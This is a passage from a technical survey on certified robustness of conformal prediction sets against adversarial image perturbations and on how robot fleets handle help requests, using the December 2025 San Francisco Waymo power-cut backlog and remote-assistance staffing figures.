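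Verifiers can also handle other measures of change and numerical predictions. When each colour value could change by only 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale, the CIFAR-10 sets grew from 1.74 to 2.26 labels. In a simulation where agents had to reach a landmark while avoiding an opponent, a network used the starting positions to predict a range for the agents' total reward over five steps. An attack of size 0.04 on those positions reduced the coverage of ordinary ranges to 74.5%. Verified ranges had coverage of at least 96.6% but were 64% to 74% wider. The network did not control the agents.

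### Fewer noisy copies

Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) tightened the smoothing bound by using the measured distribution of each label's scores across noisy copies. Two labels with the same average score of 0.70 can differ in how far an attack can move that average. If the knife's score is between 0.65 and 0.75 on every noisy copy, no attack can raise its average above 0.75. If the score is 1 on 70% of copies and 0 on the rest, the average can rise to 0.85 when ε = 0.5σ. The earlier bound assumed this second pattern for every label.

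This method reduced set sizes by half to two-thirds at larger values of ε, but the researchers used 10,000 copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, they also computed thresholds that allow for a change of 0.12 to every calibration image, which is essentially the same calculation as for an attack during use. The average set had 2.47 labels, or 3.17 with the correction for sampling error. For a change of 0.25, the averages were 4.48 and 7.32 out of 10 labels.

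Certifying against tampered labels enlarged the prediction sets much less. When an attacker changed two labels in calibration sets of 100 to 150 cases, coverage of ordinary sets fell from 89.7% to 85.9%. A threshold that allows for the two worst possible changes kept coverage at 90.1%, and the average set grew only from 1.41 to 1.62 labels. This protection would matter for a system such as CoSMO, which takes its calibration labels from a remote server, though the proof assumes a fixed calibration set rather than one that grows during use.

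Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, replace each averaged score with a count. For every label, the software finds the share of noisy copies on which the label's confidence passes a cut-off. Calibration sets the cut-off so that the true label passes on at least 60% of copies for 90% of images. When ε = 0.5σ, an attack can reduce a share of 60% to no less than

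Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) ≈ 0.40.

The software therefore accepts any label that passes on at least 40% of copies. This threshold is calculated once for all images and labels. Yes-or-no counts also allow tighter limits on the sampling error, so on CIFAR-10 the method needs about 150 copies, compared with 2,000 for the 2024 method. On ImageNet with a 90% target, the 2024 method returned every label even with 2,000 copies, because its sampling correction has to cover 1,000 classes, while the new method still gave usable sets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also report that, for the small attacks in Jeary's tests, their sets were about half the size of the verifier's.

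They list the 150 runs per image as a remaining limitation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduce this to one. The software adds noise to each calibration image once, does the same to each new image, and runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + ε/σ).

For 90% coverage under attacks of up to 0.5σ, the engineer calibrates for about 96.3%. This takes at least 26 labelled cases, so the 19 kitchen photographs would not be enough. The stricter target works because the noise limits how much coverage an attacker can remove, and it would not protect an ordinary network by itself. On ImageNet, the sets were about as small as those of the counting method with 70 to 110 copies. The reduced computation also makes it practical to use a larger, more accurate network, which shrinks the sets further.

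### Guarantees that hold on average

The single-copy method has a weaker guarantee than the other smoothing methods. Those methods ensure that any label in the clean image's ordinary set stays in the certified set after the attack, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. With a single copy, coverage under attack holds only on average over images and noise. If the knife is in the set for half of the possible noise patterns, an attack of 0.5σ can reduce that share to 31%. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage, so the robot has to draw fresh, unpredictable noise for every image.

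If a robot draws fresh noise each time it looks and acts as soon as one look gives a single label, each extra look is another chance for the label set to leave out the knife. Keeping every label that appears in any look would avoid this but make the sets larger.

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues relaxed the guarantee in a different way in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023). As Jeary and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that the changes to an image come from a known distribution and covers only a chosen proportion of them. The sets are smaller because the method can ignore the rarest and most harmful changes. This may suit sensor noise, but an attacker searching for a harmful change will look among the changes it ignores.

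*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) compares two kinds of certificate for a single label: one with a full guarantee, and one that takes less computation but whose guarantee holds only on average. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing ran the network 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it, and certified 70.06% of images. The replacement makes the certification decision from one run, using a calibrated cut-off, so it needed only 51 runs. Averaged over images, at most 5% of future images may be approved when an attack has changed their label. This method approved 56.11% of images. Using the full procedure only for images that the one-run test rejected raised the share to 72.35%, with 829 runs per image on average.

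A robot that acted alone only on certified labels would have to stop or ask for help on 30% of these images with the full method and 44% with the one that needs less computation. Under ordinary smoothing, 56.08% of images had a label that was both certified and correct, so a fifth of the certified labels were wrong. This kind of certificate shows that an attack has not changed the classifier's answer, so a classifier that always mistakes this knife for a spatula would still be certified.

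### What a limit on pixel changes leaves out

The certified attacks are small, even compared with the digital attacks in earlier tests. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the 8-step changes in the tests by Liu and colleagues can add up to a distance of 1.74, about 14 times the ε of 0.125 that Yan and colleagues certified. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.25 is too small to turn one black pixel white, which takes a distance of 1.73.

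A printed patch is far outside these limits. If it covers 30 by 30 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range, the ℓ2 distance is 26. With σ = 0.5, the correction ε/σ would be 52, and every prediction set would contain every label. Cohen and colleagues showed that, given only a classifier's behaviour under Gaussian noise, the changes it provably withstands are exactly those within an ℓ2 distance. A tighter analysis of the same noise would therefore not extend the proof to patches.

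A different kind of bound could give a guarantee against patches. The 2024 result by Zargarbashi and colleagues applies to any defined set of changes, provided that we can bound how much those changes affect the scores. For a patch, the bound could come from classifying many narrow strips of the image separately and counting how many receive each label. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and a 20-pixel-wide strip starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 49 of the 224 strips, so it can change the share of strips given any label by at most 22 percentage points. If a label's score is the share of strips given other labels, raising a threshold of 0.74 to about 0.96 would keep the guarantee.

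Certified defences against adversarial patches exist for ordinary classification. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites one based on smoothing, along with defences against image transformations. For a robot, the limit on patch size has to hold in pixels, and a patch covers more pixels as the robot approaches. A patch that is 30 pixels wide from two metres away is about 120 pixels wide from half a metre. At that width, it would touch 139 of the 224 strips, and the raised threshold would exceed 1. The robot would have to assess the object from a distance, where the object also covers fewer pixels.

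Changes in lighting or viewpoint also alter many pixels at once without hiding the object. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes a way to certify against such changes, which are hard to write as a formula. A generator network learns to produce them from examples, and the smoothing noise is added to the generator's internal code instead of the image. An engineer could train such a generator on photographs of one kitchen under many lamps. The proof would cover only the changes the generator can produce, so an attack with a torch whose glare it cannot produce would fall outside the guarantee.

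Moving an object is harder still to bound. If an attacker hides most of the knife under a cloth, the evidence for it is gone, and a prediction set that still included "knife" would have to include it for almost every cloth. A false signal to a depth sensor can place an obstacle metres from its true position, so a certificate that assumes errors of at most a few centimetres per reading would not cover it. The engineer could instead assume that the attacker can corrupt only one of several sensors, but that assumption needs its own proof.

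### Certified sets in a robot's control loop

In principle, a certified set can replace an ordinary one in pessimistic planning, so that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most α even under an attack of size ε. The proof still requires the clean images to be exchangeable with the calibration images. The certificate covers the difference between a clean image x and its attacked version x̃, but not a change in x itself. It therefore doesn't protect against closed-loop shift, or against an attacker who leaves the image alone and puts an unusual but real knife on the counter.

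Certificates for long missions need more calibration data. With the single-copy method and ε = 0.5σ, the 100-step mission in the earlier example would need about 13,300 calibration cases instead of 1,999.

Some methods may be too slow for a robot even if they are accurate enough. If a robot's detector takes 50 milliseconds per image, processing 150 copies in sequence takes 7.5 seconds. In PwC's slower trials, the robot replanned once a second. Processing the copies in parallel would help, but a battery-powered robot may not have the hardware. The single-copy method and verification during calibration are much more practical because each requires only one network run per new image.

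Certified label sets do not help if an attack makes the detector miss the knife altogether. The single-copy method also applies beyond labels, to numerical predictions and to conformal risk control, which Bethell and colleagues used for hazard maps. Its developers demonstrated it on the pixels that a network marks as "car". A certified hazard map would limit the average share of hazardous pixels it misses in attacked images.

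In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) built a control loop around sets of possible states, but for accidental errors rather than attacks. They sample pairs of true and perceived states and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range as well as an estimate. The model turns each perceived state into an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. A learning algorithm then searches jointly for a controller and a barrier function, a mathematical certificate that the system stays in its safe region as long as the true state is inside the ellipsoid. They tested the method in simulation, including on a car that keeps its lane using a camera and a neural network.

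If the search fails, the software collects more samples where the uncertainty is too large. When very different true states produce the same perceived state, there may be no safe controller, and the software lists the perceived states responsible. Attacks can create this situation, for example by making a car near the edge of its lane appear to be in the centre. Sun and colleagues treat perception as a fixed function that they can sample, so if an attacker later changes the road markings, their ellipsoids still describe the old function. Covering a bounded attack would mean enlarging each ellipsoid by the largest error the attack can cause and finding a controller that is safe for every state in the larger region.

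## Help requests and precautionary stops in deployed fleets

Certified sets are larger than ordinary ones, so a robot that uses them will stop or ask for help more often. The trials that measured these interruptions mostly had one robot at a time and a helper who answered at once. In one such trial, KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help at 67% of its steps. Driverless taxi companies have thousands of cars and a small staff to answer them, and an accident in December 2025 showed what can happen when many cars ask at the same time.

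### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, including streets where the robotaxi company Waymo was operating.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog.

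Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., help requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot.

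Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, totaling at least 53 hours. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to move them after the rest.

Waymo did not say how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited for answers, which would be the most direct measures of the burden of asking for help. The number of stops is only a rough substitute because it includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers. Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

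Waymo does not publish the rule by which its cars decide to ask for help, and its accounts do not mention conformal prediction or prediction sets. The power cut is therefore evidence about what happens after a car has decided to stop and ask, and does not test any calibration method.

### The harm a stopped car can do

Getting stuck was safe for Scarbro's simulated aircraft, but a stopped car on a city street can block other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed for the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes.

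The backlog also delayed calls on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. In June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

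The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes the true number was much higher because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports, but it also says it cannot separate the effects of the robotaxis in its records from those of the power cut. Slow answers to help requests do not explain every case, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car out of their way at about 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before requests surged.

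Some robotaxis also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. For example, an employee could confirm that the second car in a line may cross, but it would still be stuck behind the first.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo published staffing figures after questions from Congress. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, an agent gives advice, and the driving software can accept or reject it. Fewer agents are available when a stopped car must be moved, since only a specialised team in the United States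 can do this, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

These figures put a rough ceiling on how often the cars can request help. Waymo says its fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each answer took two minutes (an invented figure), 70 agents could give at most 2,100 answers an hour, or about one for every 11 miles of driving. Quicker answers would raise the ceiling, but the real rate must be below it because agents need some idle time to answer promptly.

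All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Markey also asked what share of the requests led staff to change the vehicle's plan. An engineer could use that share to judge how many of the requests were worth making.

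Motional, another robotaxi developer, said in its letter, which the senator published with Aurora's, that about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6% because its cars have become better at driving around them. If the number of other requests per mile had stayed the same, total requests per mile would have fallen by nearly 90%. Motional gave no totals, so the other requests may equally have grown.

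Much of the senator's report concerns the delay in the connection between car and agent. Waymo gives a median delay of 0.15 seconds from its US centres and 0.25 seconds from abroad. This delay hardly mattered during the power cut, because the cars were waiting for an agent to become free.

### When requests outrun answers

An invented fleet shows how quickly such a wait can grow. A company has 600 delivery robots, and each one asks for help on average once per hour of movement and stands still until it gets an answer. An answer takes 1.5 minutes. With 20 people on duty, the company can answer

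20 × 60 / 1.5 = 800 requests per hour.

If all 600 robots are moving, they send about 600 requests an hour, which keeps 15 of the 20 people busy. If each robot sends more than 800/600 = 1.33 requests an hour, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The table gives long-run averages, assuming requests arrive at random times.

| Requests per hour of movement | Minutes per answer | Average wait before someone responds | Robots standing still |
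|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 seconds | 15 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 34 seconds | 26 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 13.5 minutes | 200 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 57 minutes | 400 |

A 30% increase in requests adds half a minute of waiting, while a 100% increase adds more than 13 minutes and leaves a third of the fleet stopped. The backlog stops growing at that point only because a waiting robot sends no new requests. The 400 robots still moving send 800 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. In the last row, the situation is also harder to judge, so each answer takes twice as long and two thirds of the robots are stopped.

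The backlog of help requests persists after the request rate falls. If the rate fell from 2.0 back to 1.0 requests per hour of movement, and each answer took 1.5 minutes, the staff would need more than half an hour to return to normal. Something similar may have happened in San Francisco, where the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service.

Small increases in a calibration target can also use up the reserve. In CoFineLLM's tests, raising the target from 95% to 96% produced 37% more questions. The same relative increase would take this fleet from 1.0 to 1.37 requests an hour, just past its limit. An engineer testing one robot with one helper would see a few extra questions and no delay.

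A help rate measured in calibration is an average, which suits a fleet whose robots run into difficulty independently of one another. Dark traffic lights are rare on an ordinary day and would add little to that average, but during a power cut nearly every car in the area meets them. The new cases are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the help requests arrive together. An attacker who enlarged the prediction sets of many robots at once would have the same effect. A fleet staffed for the average would have too few operators in either event, while staffing for the worst hour means paying people who are idle for most of the year.

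### Asking less often

Waymo responded by taking steps to reduce the number of requests. Its filing lists an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason the lights are off. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a city hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

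Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, when its operation was smaller. Whether removing them makes the fleet less safe in a blackout depends on how often agents told a car to stay where it was, a figure Waymo has not published. If agents approved nearly every request, removing the checks has little effect on safety.

A team that used prediction sets could make a similar change by calibrating separately for dark lights in known power cuts. The 7,000 crossings on 20 December would be plenty of data for this if someone labelled them, though they all come from one city on one day. With a separate threshold, the cars would ask for help less often at these intersections only if they judge them well. Both approaches depend on the region being marked correctly, and a wrong mark would change the behaviour of every car in the area at once, whereas a detector's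 mistake usually affects one car.

Another remedy is for the vehicle to wait out of the way instead of stopping in its lane. Aurora says that if nobody answers a help request, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop, and the company may send someone to the car if remote help fails. Moving out of the way requires free space nearby and enough confidence in the perception system to drive there. A car that stopped because it was unsure of its surroundings may lack that confidence.

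### Answers under pressure

More staff would shorten the queue, but agents' answers also have to be right. Psychologists call the loss of trust that follows many false alarms the cry-wolf effect. An agent who has confirmed 50 harmless dark lights in a row may look less carefully at the next one, and the pressure of a long queue adds to that risk. Waymo has not said whether its agents made more mistakes on 20 December.

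The senator's report describes a case in which US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software did not do so in this case. KnowNo's proof does not cover this kind of failure because it assumes that the helper answers correctly. One incident cannot show how often agents are wrong, because an error rate also depends on the number of requests.
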